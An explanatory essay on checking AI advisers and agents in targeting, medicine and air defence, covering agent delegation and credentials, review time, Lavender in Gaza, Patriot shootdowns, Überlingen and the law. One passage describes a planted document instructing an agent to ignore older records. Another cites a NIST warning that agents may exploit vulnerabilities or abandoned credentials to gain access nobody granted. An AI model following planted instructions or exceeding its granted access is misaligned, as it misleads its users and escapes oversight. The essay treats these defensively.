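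An agent that receives an officer's question about a building may pass part of it to an imagery agent, which may have a third agent translate a sign. The request to the third agent needs to show whose authority that agent is acting under and what limits the officer set. If each agent only vouches for the next, those limits can be lost before they reach the third agent.

One remedy is a credential that an agent can narrow but not widen before passing it on. If the officer allows the first agent to read records for one district, that agent might give the imagery agent permission for only one street, which the imagery agent couldn't widen to the whole district. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, points out that cryptography can enforce such limits, but that a model may have chosen them. If the first agent picks the wrong street, the credential will still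 restrict the imagery agent to that street.

Actions can also be harmless separately but harmful together. An agent may have good reasons to read a secret file and to email a contractor, but it shouldn't do one right after the other. Bounded Agents, a system the survey describes, keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations. These combinations are harder to catch when one agent reads the file and another sends the email, because neither agent's history contains both steps.

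A similar problem arises when an agent combines information from several sources. Booth and colleagues ask how to decide how sensitive the combined answer is and whether the user may see it. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot had combined public information with secret signals intelligence.

Withdrawing permission gets complicated when people share an agent. Suppose two officers use the same imagery agent and one leaves the unit. Cancelling all of the agent's access would cut off the other officer too. VERA, another system in the survey, cancels only the link from the departing officer and lets the agent keep its access as long as another independent authorisation is valid. The unit would still have to make sure that the departing officer's unfinished requests didn't continue under the remaining officer's authority.

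Revocation also takes effect only when a service checks for it. If a database updates its list of cancelled credentials once an hour, a cancelled credential may keep working for up to an hour. An agent that sends ten queries a second could send up to 36,000 in that time.

### Shared accounts and stolen credentials

When ten analysts and their agents use one account, the log shows what the account did but not who used it. The team can't withdraw one analyst's access without changing the password for everyone. NIST warns of the same problem when an agent runs on a user's own computer under that user's account, because the agent gets all of the user's access and its actions look like the user's.

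Many agents use keys that stay valid for months, often because that is the fastest way to get an agent working. NIST notes that people leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and anyone who finds one can use it. A thief who steals a one-year key at a random point in its life can use it for six months on average, compared with under eight minutes for a token that lasts 15 minutes.

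A service can also require the sender to prove in each request that it holds the secret key matching its token, so a stolen token is useless without the key. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the computer where the agent runs, because the attacker can send requests from there with the agent's token and key. Narrow permissions still limit the damage in that case.

NIST warns that an automated agent pursuing its goal may exploit a vulnerability or use an abandoned credential to gain more access than anyone gave it. Deleting old accounts and keys therefore matters more once an organisation starts to use agents.

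People asked to approve every new request for access tend to approve requests without checking them. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding a victim's phone with login prompts until the victim accepts one. South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for routine access and human approval only for rare or sensitive actions. Someone must then decide in advance which actions are sensitive, and a wrong choice could let a critical action through unnoticed.

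### A properly identified agent that is wrong

An agent can have its own identity, a valid delegation and narrow permissions, and still misread a file or follow the wrong instructions. If a planted document contains an instruction to ignore records from before 2020, the agent may follow it in queries that carry the officer's valid delegation. The database has no basis for rejecting these queries, because the officer allowed the agent to read the records.

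Booth and colleagues ask how agents might record their intentions as well as their actions in a log that nobody can secretly alter. An agent's account of its intentions is weaker evidence than a record of its actions, because the model that acts also writes the account and may get it wrong, even if nobody alters the log.

Good logs make it easier to repair the damage from an agent's errors. Suppose a team discovers in June that an update in May made its agent misread dates. The agent has answered 4,000 questions since the update, but the team can see from the log that only 60 of the answers relied on a date. Analysts can recheck those 60 and warn whoever acted on them. If the agent had used a shared account and nobody had recorded the model version, they might have to recheck all 4,000.

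Verification could also make a wrong answer more convincing. The false report on the Chinese ship seemed more reliable because it was formatted as a standard intelligence report, and a label such as "verified agent" might have the same effect on a busy commander. A label such as "from the imagery agent, not yet checked by an analyst" would be less likely to mislead.

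## How much checking is possible when time is short?

While a team checks a recommendation, a missile launcher may drive away or a patient may get worse. A check is worth making when

p × c × L > D

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and c is the chance that the check catches the error in time to act. L is the loss prevented by catching the error, and D is the loss the delay causes.

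Suppose that 2% of an adviser's drug orders are wrong, a pharmacist catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each wrong order that gets through keeps a patient in hospital for five extra days. Checking then saves an average of 0.08 days per order (0.02 × 0.8 × 5), or about two hours. The check is worth making if waiting for it delays the average patient's recovery by less than that. This is clearly the case for most tablets, but a patient whose heart has stopped can't wait for the pharmacist.

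Reviewers can use the same rule to decide when to stop checking. If a busy reviewer would catch 60% of errors in the first five minutes of a review and another 10% in the next 25, they should usually spend those 25 minutes on five other cases, at five minutes each.

Teams can misjudge all four quantities. For p, they may use the adviser's average error rate when the adviser is much more likely to be wrong about the case in front of them. An adviser that is wrong 2% of the time overall might be wrong 20% of the time about buildings that nobody has confirmed for ten years. For c, they may count any review as a check, even if the analyst only rereads the file that caused the adviser's error.

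Teams can easily underestimate L, because the loss often falls on other people and is discovered late or never. They can also easily overestimate D, since everything feels urgent in a crisis. For example, a naval base can't move away as a mobile launcher can, so a team that gives both the same deadline will skip checks on the base that it had time to make.

### Minutes per recommendation

If an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations a day and each needs a 30-minute review, the team needs 500 hours of reviewing a day. That takes about 21 reviewers on duty around the clock, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift every day. With only five reviewers on duty around the clock, each recommendation gets about seven minutes.

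In the American campaign against Iran, the military used AI to hit 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, reported in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That is about one target every three minutes. Reviewing each for 30 minutes would take 1,000 hours, or 10 to 11 reviewers on duty around the clock, which is a small number for the US military. If each target needed four hours, perhaps because analysts had to compare old images and consult another agency, the number would rise to 83. Planners may have reviewed many of the targets before the war, so the pace of the strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

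Software has also reduced the number of people who handle a target. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022, 20 people at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Many of the 2,000 presumably spent their time copying and passing on information, which software can do faster and with fewer errors. But some of them would also have noticed mistakes. If the 2,000 had each handled one target a day, each of the 20 would have to handle 100, which leaves about seven minutes per target in a 12-hour shift. The comparison does not include an error rate for either group.

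Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM said in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. A team could use some of the time saved for checks. If preparing a target used to take five hours and now takes five minutes, adding a 30-minute check still leaves the process more than eight times as fast. The saving leaves no time for checks only if commanders use all of it to strike more targets or to strike sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest using AI to shorten the 72-hour cycle in which the American military plans its daily air sorties. Planners who shorten the cycle would need to reserve time for checks that staff can now fit into those three days.

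### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known account of very short reviews comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. They said that a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that Lavender had classified about 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man. A separate assessment of expected harm to civilians still had to follow.

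The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to The Guardian. It denied using AI to identify militants and described the program as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said the database is not a list of people cleared for attack, that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that IDF procedures require an assessment of civilian harm for each target.

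Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds them partly compatible and asks what further checks followed the machine's initial analysis. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) reports that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which would make careful checks more valuable.

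If the officers are right, time really was short. Doing 37,000 reviews takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each, which would occupy 21 reviewers day and night for more than five weeks.

But the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. Checking for a man's voice could catch a mistake only when Lavender had marked a woman. According to the senior officer, a common error arose when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother, and this check would have missed that error however long the analyst listened.

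A 10% error rate across the whole list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The true number could have been higher. The same officer said the army lowered the rating needed for a strike on days when it ran out of targets, and people with lower ratings were presumably more likely to have been wrongly marked than those in the original sample.

Another officer defended the practice by arguing that verification was worth an analyst's time only for senior commanders. This judges the stakes by the target's rank, but a mistaken strike on a home kills the wrong man, and perhaps his family, whatever his recorded rank. Two of the officers told +972 Magazine that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so the harm from an error was large. Delay would probably have done little harm, since one officer described these men as of little importance in the fighting. Under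 the rule, a target's low military value is a reason to check it first or leave it alone.

### When waiting can also kill

In air defence, the enemy determines how much time a crew has to decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on air defence systems such as Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how this happened in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

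The Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. They had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch. Units left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

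The standby rule created a pause, but nobody used it to check whether the track was real. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that the order would end the pause.

The Air Force, which controlled the batteries, then forbade their crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that permission. No more missiles came, so nobody knows how many people would have died because of the restriction.

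A rough calculation shows that even a short check can lose more lives than it saves. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, including the two mistakes. Suppose that a ten-second check would catch half of such mistakes, that each aircraft carries two people, and that a real missile would kill 20. The check would save about 0.18 lives per engagement (2/11 × 0.5 × 2), but it would lose more than that if the delay let through more than about one real missile in 90. Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the conclusion is similar for a wide range of rates. A crew should check if it has a minute to spare, but may be right not to if it has only five seconds.

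Hawley accepts that some attacks require a high level of automation. When many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who insist on supervising each engagement may be overwhelmed. He puts more weight on training crews with hard and ambiguous cases, so that they learn when to distrust the system. Since 2003 the Army has taught trainees how to query the system about what it has identified, but Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes in later tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

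### Whom does speed protect?

Commanders have good reasons to want speed. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts to process it. That information could include signs that a building is a clinic as well as signs that it is a barracks. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that faster and broader analysis may help commanders comply with the law of war. Speed can also save civilians directly. If a launcher will fire at a city in ten minutes, a 30-minute review would end too late to prevent the attack.

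One of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine gave a different reason for relying on the machine, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger probably distort judgement, but a program can't correct for them if angry people choose the threshold and the number of civilian deaths they will accept.

ARI argues, however, that approval becomes a formality under time pressure because operators end up ratifying the machine's decisions. Experiments in medicine give this some support, as people relied more on AI advice when their time was limited. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses made a related argument to Congress in September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

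The Israeli figures also give reason to doubt that haste was necessary. The IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote an Israeli colonel who said that AI had, for the first time, let the military assemble targets faster than it attacked them. If so, analysts could have checked the waiting targets without delaying any strikes. But the officers who described Lavender remember that they ran out of targets and their superiors shouted for more. The colonel spoke in the first days of the war, so both accounts may be accurate for different weeks.

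Whether speed protects people depends on how a team uses it. An adviser that finds three more pieces of evidence about one building makes a mistake easier to catch. If it proposes three more buildings instead, the analyst has a quarter of the time to check each one. The argument that speed saves lives is strong for incoming missiles and launchers about to fire, but weak for buildings, which don't move, and for people a military can find at home most nights.

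### Checking before the crisis

Checking fixed data in peacetime takes analysts' time but doesn't delay any decisions. Once fighting starts, they only need to find out whether a site has changed since its last check. With a new image, this may take two minutes instead of the 30 needed for a full review.

Fixed sites should therefore come first in peacetime. American analysts reportedly followed the reverse order in the rush before the Iran war.

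Other teams can also check information in advance. A hospital can confirm a patient's weight and allergies on admission, before an AI adviser recommends a dose in an emergency. An air defence unit can test its identification equipment and confirm the routes of friendly aircraft before the first alarm. Preparation works less well when a team can't predict which records it will need, or when circumstances change after the check, such as when an enemy moves into a building.

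### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

With five reviewers on duty, 1,000 recommendations a day get seven minutes each if the team treats them all alike. The team can do better by giving more time to actions that nobody can undo:

| Recommendation | Number per day | Check | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't be undone, such as a strike | 100 | 30 minutes each | 50 |
| Costly to undo, such as moving a unit | 300 | 8 minutes each | 40 |
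| Easy to undo, such as redirecting a drone's camera | 600 | 30 minutes each for 60 chosen at random | 30 |

The total is 120 hours, exactly what five reviewers on duty around the clock can provide. Every strike now gets a full review. This works only if most recommendations are minor. If all 1,000 are strikes, the team has to find more reviewers or approve fewer strikes.

The sorting can also go wrong if the adviser sorts its own recommendations. For example, if its file lists a school as part of a naval base, it may rate the risk to civilians as low and send the case for a quick look. It is safer to sort by facts that don't depend on the adviser's conclusion, such as the type of action, the size of the munition and the date someone last confirmed the site's use.

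Sampling the minor cases shows whether the error rate is rising, but doesn't catch most of the errors. If 1% of the 600 minor recommendations are wrong, there are six errors a day, and a random sample of 60 will include one about every other day. Missing the rest is tolerable when someone can simply point the camera back, but not when the recommendations are for strikes. If the Israeli sample contained 300 people, it measured Lavender's 90% accuracy to within about three or four percentage points. The army may therefore have known the error rate quite well, but the sampling did not protect the people outside the sample whom the program had wrongly marked.

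### Slowing the intake

If 1,000 recommendations arrive each day and reviewers can check 800, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After five days, 1,000 cases are waiting and a new case waits 30 hours for review. By then, its evidence may be out of date, and the reviewers will be under pressure to hurry.

A team can prevent this by limiting new cases. When the queue passes a set length, the software can stop adding cases or accept only those with the strongest evidence. +972 Magazine describes officers setting the threshold according to the demand for targets, and lowering it when the list ran short. A limit based on review capacity would have raised the threshold whenever analysts fell behind.

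A limit on recommendations excludes some that are right. A hospital that raises its threshold for sepsis alerts will miss some patients with sepsis. That may still be better than sending nurses more alerts than they can answer, because they would then miss some patients anyway, without choosing which. An air defence crew can't use this method because it can't control how many missiles arrive.

### A legal minimum

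Lawmakers could also set a minimum time for a decision. ARI proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the requirement if the mission made it necessary, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

ARI bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp a traffic scene. In less than about three seconds, people can't form even a minimal picture of the situation, and after about seven seconds they gain little more. But a driver has everything relevant in view, while an officer who wants to know whether a building is still a barracks may have to find another image or telephone someone, which takes longer than five seconds.

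The proposal wouldn't cover an officer who approves targets from an adviser's list, since it concerns weapons that would otherwise attack on their own. Even if it did, it would hardly slow anyone down. Its minimum of five seconds per target would let one person approve 720 targets an hour, and the time reported from Gaza was already 20 seconds. The exemption for defensive systems would probably also cover Patriot, although ARI uses the 2003 shootdowns as evidence for its case.

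ARI acknowledges that operators need more than time. They also need training, well-designed screens and commanders who expect them to question the machine. The proposal's main benefit is probably that it would make human approval the default and require commanders to justify exceptions. For advisers, a minimum standard of evidence would improve checking more than a minimum number of seconds, which an officer could satisfy just by waiting. A rule could require, for example, that someone has confirmed a building's use within the past year, or that a source outside the adviser's data supports the identification. The rule would need an exception for launchers about to fire, but few fixed sites would qualify for it.

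## Who may overrule whom, and what do the rules require?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes. In the last minute, an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend, and seven seconds later they received an automatic cockpit warning to climb. They obeyed the controller. The cargo crew received an automatic warning to descend and obeyed it, so both planes descended until they collided, 36 seconds after the warnings.

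The warnings came from TCAS, a collision avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. At high altitude, it alerts the crew to traffic about 48 seconds before that point and issues an instruction to climb or descend at 35 seconds. The computers on the two planes coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* concludes that the planes would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because the two crews followed different rules. They would probably also have missed if both crews had ignored TCAS. The cargo plane had been flying at 36,000 feet and the collision happened at 34,890, so the Russian jet would have passed about 1,100 feet below if the cargo plane had stayed level.

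Each crew did what its training required. The manual for the Russian jet described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The cargo airline trained its pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control but elsewhere instructed pilots to follow it.

The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster over Japan 17 months earlier. A controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him instead of TCAS, while the other plane's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The 747 dived at the last moment, seriously injuring nine people on board.

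### The rule after Überlingen

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, changed its rules on collision-avoidance warnings in November 2003. The British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow such a warning immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may decline only if following it would endanger the aircraft. A note in ICAO's version also gives precedence to stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings.

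The rule binds the controller too. Once a pilot reports a TCAS warning, the controller must not try to change the plane's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for keeping the plane apart from others that its manoeuvre affects. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the plane is back on its cleared path, or after giving it a new one that the crew acknowledges.

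This works only if the controller knows about the warning. At Überlingen, the cargo crew reported its warning 23 seconds after it began. By then, the controller had turned to another radar screen. Investigators later recommended sending TCAS warnings to controllers automatically.

### Why a general adviser is different

Strict obedience to TCAS makes sense partly because, as Germany's air accident investigator (the BFU) concluded, a pilot has no better basis for the decision. In the case the BFU investigated, the two planes were approaching each other at about 710 knots. At night, pilots can hardly judge another plane's height or distance by eye, and they may even be looking at the wrong plane. TCAS also updates faster and more accurately than the controller's radar, according to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal. Disobeying is also dangerous because the other crew manoeuvres on the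 assumption that both crews will comply.

Although TCAS had also been in service for about a decade, and its developers had revised it after trials in several countries, it still had a weakness. TCAS can reverse its instructions when a crew goes the wrong way, but at Überlingen the planes never met the conditions for a reversal, one of which was a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. A version published in 2008 allows more reversals. So even a system that people must obey needs continued improvement.

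A targeting adviser answers many kinds of question, and its users often have hours to order a new image or call someone who knows the building. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Whether to climb is a puzzle, while an enemy commander's intent is closer to a mystery, and a good record on puzzles is weak evidence of how well an adviser handles mysteries.

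Pfaff also cites an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Inattention matters a great deal when an adviser's safety depends on someone noticing a bad recommendation, but it matters less for TCAS because nobody needs to judge the warning before acting on it.

A team could still borrow the TCAS rule for one function of a general adviser. For example, if the software finds a school on a public map at the location of a proposed target, the rule could forbid a strike until someone has resolved the mismatch. A false alarm would delay the strike, and planners wouldn't have to trust the adviser's judgement about anything else. The case for requiring people to obey is much weaker when the adviser recommends an attack.

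### Authority to reject, halt and escalate

The copilot in the Russian cockpit doubted the decision to descend. He had no assigned duties that night because an instructor had taken the right-hand seat and was in command. The copilot pointed out the TCAS warning to climb, and the instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and a few seconds before the collision he repeated that the warning was to climb.

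The BFU thinks that he probably understood TCAS well but that his remarks weren't assertive enough to make the instructor reconsider. It also describes a large difference in authority between them. Nobody can hold a proper discussion in 36 seconds, so the crew needed a rule that settled the question beforehand. A targeting cell usually has more time, so it can arrange for a junior analyst's doubt to have an effect even if the analyst expresses it timidly.

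One workable arrangement for targets that can wait would be:

| Step | Who may take it | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a recommendation | The analyst or reviewer handling it | The reason |
| Halt an action | Anyone on the team with a specific factual doubt | The doubt and the time |
| Lift the halt | The approver, once someone other than the target's proposer has answered the doubt | The answer and its source |
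| Waive a warning without an answer | A named senior officer | The reason and the risk accepted |

It makes sense to let more people halt a strike than approve one, because a strike can't be undone and a halt usually can. But if five people can each halt a strike, and each independently halts 2% of sound strikes by mistake, together they will delay almost 10% of them. That is tolerable when the target is a building, but when it is a launcher about to fire, commanders need to decide in advance which doubts are serious enough to halt the strike.

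A doubt can also get lost before it reaches the commander. Suppose an analyst's doubt has to pass through a team leader, an intelligence chief and a legal officer. If each of them passes on 80% of the doubts they hear, only about half reach the commander (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Attaching the doubt to the target's record, where only an authorised answer can close it, would avoid those losses and stop people from reading silence as agreement.

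An adviser that reports straight to the commander creates a different problem. Traditionally, staff assemble the information before the commander sees it, and some of them notice errors as they do. Pfaff expects machines to take over much of the sorting and correlating, leaving people to interpret the result. If the commander receives that result first, the staff may end up defending a choice the commander has already made. Their review will also be less useful if none of them has worked with the underlying evidence.

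Routing everything through the staff also takes time, and senior staff can filter out an inconvenient warning as easily as a false one. A sensible compromise is to show the adviser's output to the commander and staff together, but require the staff to record their view before the commander approves anything that can wait. The commander could still overrule them, but an investigator could later see from the record that this had happened and what the commander knew at the time.

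The person who waives a warning should also record the waiver and the reason for it, because an assistant who fills in the form later may not know the reason. According to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed warnings about old target data before the Minab strike. A name and reason recorded for each waived warning would show whether someone weighed a particular risk or dismissed a whole list of warnings at once. Recording takes time, so if a warning appears on every target, people will mostly copy earlier reasons. In that case, it is better to fix the data or make the warning more specific.

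### What is a human approver worth?

Supporters and critics of military AI agree that a person's approval isn't much of a safeguard by itself, but they draw different conclusions. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) say that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer adequate. They expect AI to play an essential part in command, and think that more oversight of the technology won't prevent its misuse. They would rather change the organisation around it, including training, careers, decision-making and the size and composition of headquarters. They say future commanders should understand their "artificial teammates" well enough to challenge them.

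Pfaff, who works at the US Army War College, also wants to judge people and software as one system. Commanders would decide which functions to delegate and which judgements to keep, and would watch whether the system's picture of the battlefield was drifting away from actual conditions. This gives them more to do than approve or reject recommendations. The approach also depends on feedback, and a unit will get little feedback if it never learns who was in the buildings it struck.

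Villar, who studies international law, takes the most critical view in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Villar worries that drawing the line there suggests a strike is acceptable as long as a person authorises it. The law requires a judgement about the particular circumstances, such as whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting at that moment. An AI adviser that turns correlations into a finished target profile may leave the approver without the context to make that judgement. The approver's presence then reassures the public that soldiers are taking care, even though they may be unable to do so.

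Villar accepts systems that only gather and display information, because people can still assess it for themselves, but objects to software that generates the target. This distinction is useful but a little too sharp, because a ranked list with the dated images behind each entry may leave an officer better informed than a display with 10,000 unsorted reports. But Villar's objection does fit the reviews that Israeli officers described in Gaza, where an officer spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was a man.

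In practice, approval is a check only if the approver could have discovered something that would have changed the decision. That requires access to evidence from outside the adviser, time to use it, and permission to refuse. Balis and O'Neill's reforms could provide all three, but they largely set aside legal and ethical questions. Their main concern is trust, which can weaken the check because an officer who trusts the adviser more will probably open fewer of the files behind its advice.

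### Blame and control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. An officer who approves a target from a list may be in this position. The officer's name is on the approval, although they didn't write the old database entry, choose the adviser's threshold or set the daily number of targets.

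The Überlingen controller's case shows that a person can be responsible for a situation without fully controlling it. He was working alone while his colleague rested, a practice management had long accepted at night. Technicians had switched off the main telephones and the visual collision alert, and he didn't fully know what the radar lacked in backup mode. An unexpected arrival then forced him to move between screens ten feet apart. The BFU listed his late reaction as an immediate cause, but it also found systemic causes in the company's staffing and in the contradictory TCAS rules.

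In 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court looked beyond the controller's actions, convicting four of the air traffic company's managers and clearing four other employees.

Approvers should still bear responsibility, because they can refuse, and because if nobody answers for the final decision, everyone can blame somebody else. A fair inquiry would consider what each person could have known and changed. It would hold the approver responsible for ignoring a visible doubt, the database's owner for leaving a known error in place, and the commander for setting a pace that made checking impossible. The TCAS rule follows the same principle by suspending the controller's responsibility while the controller can't direct the plane.

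### The duty to verify targets

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is the main treaty rule on checking a target. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, not a civilian or a civilian object, and that it has no special protection. This duty falls on people, both the planners and the commander who approves the attack, so an AI adviser can't take it on for them.

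The article also requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. So even after a strike is approved, a team needs a way to get new information to whoever can still call it off. Under Article 52, if attackers doubt whether a school or other normally civilian building is being used to help the enemy's military action, they must presume that it isn't.

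How much checking the treaty requires depends largely on the word "feasible", which Britain and several other states understand as what is practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. The treaty doesn't mention AI or set a maximum age for an image, a minimum number of sources or a length of time for the review.

Better software arguably makes the duty more demanding. If a program can compare a target file with a public map in seconds, a commander will struggle to argue that the comparison wasn't feasible. Lack of time is also a poor excuse when the attacker set the pace.

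The United States, Israel and Iran haven't ratified the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the protocol. American doctrine makes target vetting optional, but a commander who skips it still has to verify the target another way.

### Does US Directive 3000.09 cover advisers?

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) calls it a myth that the American Directive 3000.09 requires a human in the loop, though people often cite it as doing so. Horowitz knows the directive well, since the Pentagon gave him the job of updating it in 2022. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Commanders may exercise that judgement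 when they decide to deploy a weapon, and need not approve each target.

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human input, a definition that Human Rights Watch (2023) traces to the 2012 version. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive therefore covers software in a semi-autonomous weapon that points out possible targets to the operator.

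The directive most likely doesn't apply to a separate planning program. Maven can put a building on a list, and an officer can approve it and send the coordinates to a missile crew, without Maven being part of a weapon. A wrong identification could lead to the destruction of the same building whether the software is inside the weapon or outside it. The directive's coverage therefore depends on whether the software is part of a weapon, which has little to do with how much harm its mistakes can cause.

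The Pentagon's strictest check on autonomous weapons requires a panel of senior officials to approve some of them before development and again before use. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent.

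On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, so its future is uncertain. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over replacing them, and notes that people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

Days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put some of these principles into law, which the Pentagon couldn't change on its own. Covered systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could include a strike that someone stopped in time.

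These records would help an investigator work out whether a person or the software had proposed a target, but they wouldn't necessarily show why an officer ignored a warning. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what human judgement would look like. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang considered the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain.

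### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act goes into much more detail about oversight, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore doesn't apply to a European army's AI targeting adviser, though it would cover a police force's use of the same software for ordinary law enforcement.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, policing and border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For instance, a hospital's AI adviser would need to let the doctor reject its advice, but the article doesn't guarantee that the doctor has enough time to find an error.

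Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

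The word "authority" matters because a nurse who may only forward an alarm can't override it, however well trained. The Act sets no maximum number of cases per overseer and no minimum share of errors the overseer must catch. An organisation could probably meet the formal requirements with a reviewer who misses most of the adviser's mistakes.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be. If lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

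It is also unclear how separate the two checks must be. The Act's introductory text suggests that automatic log entries for each person may be enough. But neither a log nor a second signature can show whether the second person compared the faces or just agreed with the first.

For listed uses such as biometrics and policing, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. They also agreed to move the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

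### International talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. The treaty's expert group works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. According to Villar, its members still hadn't agreed by April 2026 on what human involvement requires. Some would accept "appropriate" or "sufficient" involvement, while others want "meaningful" human control.

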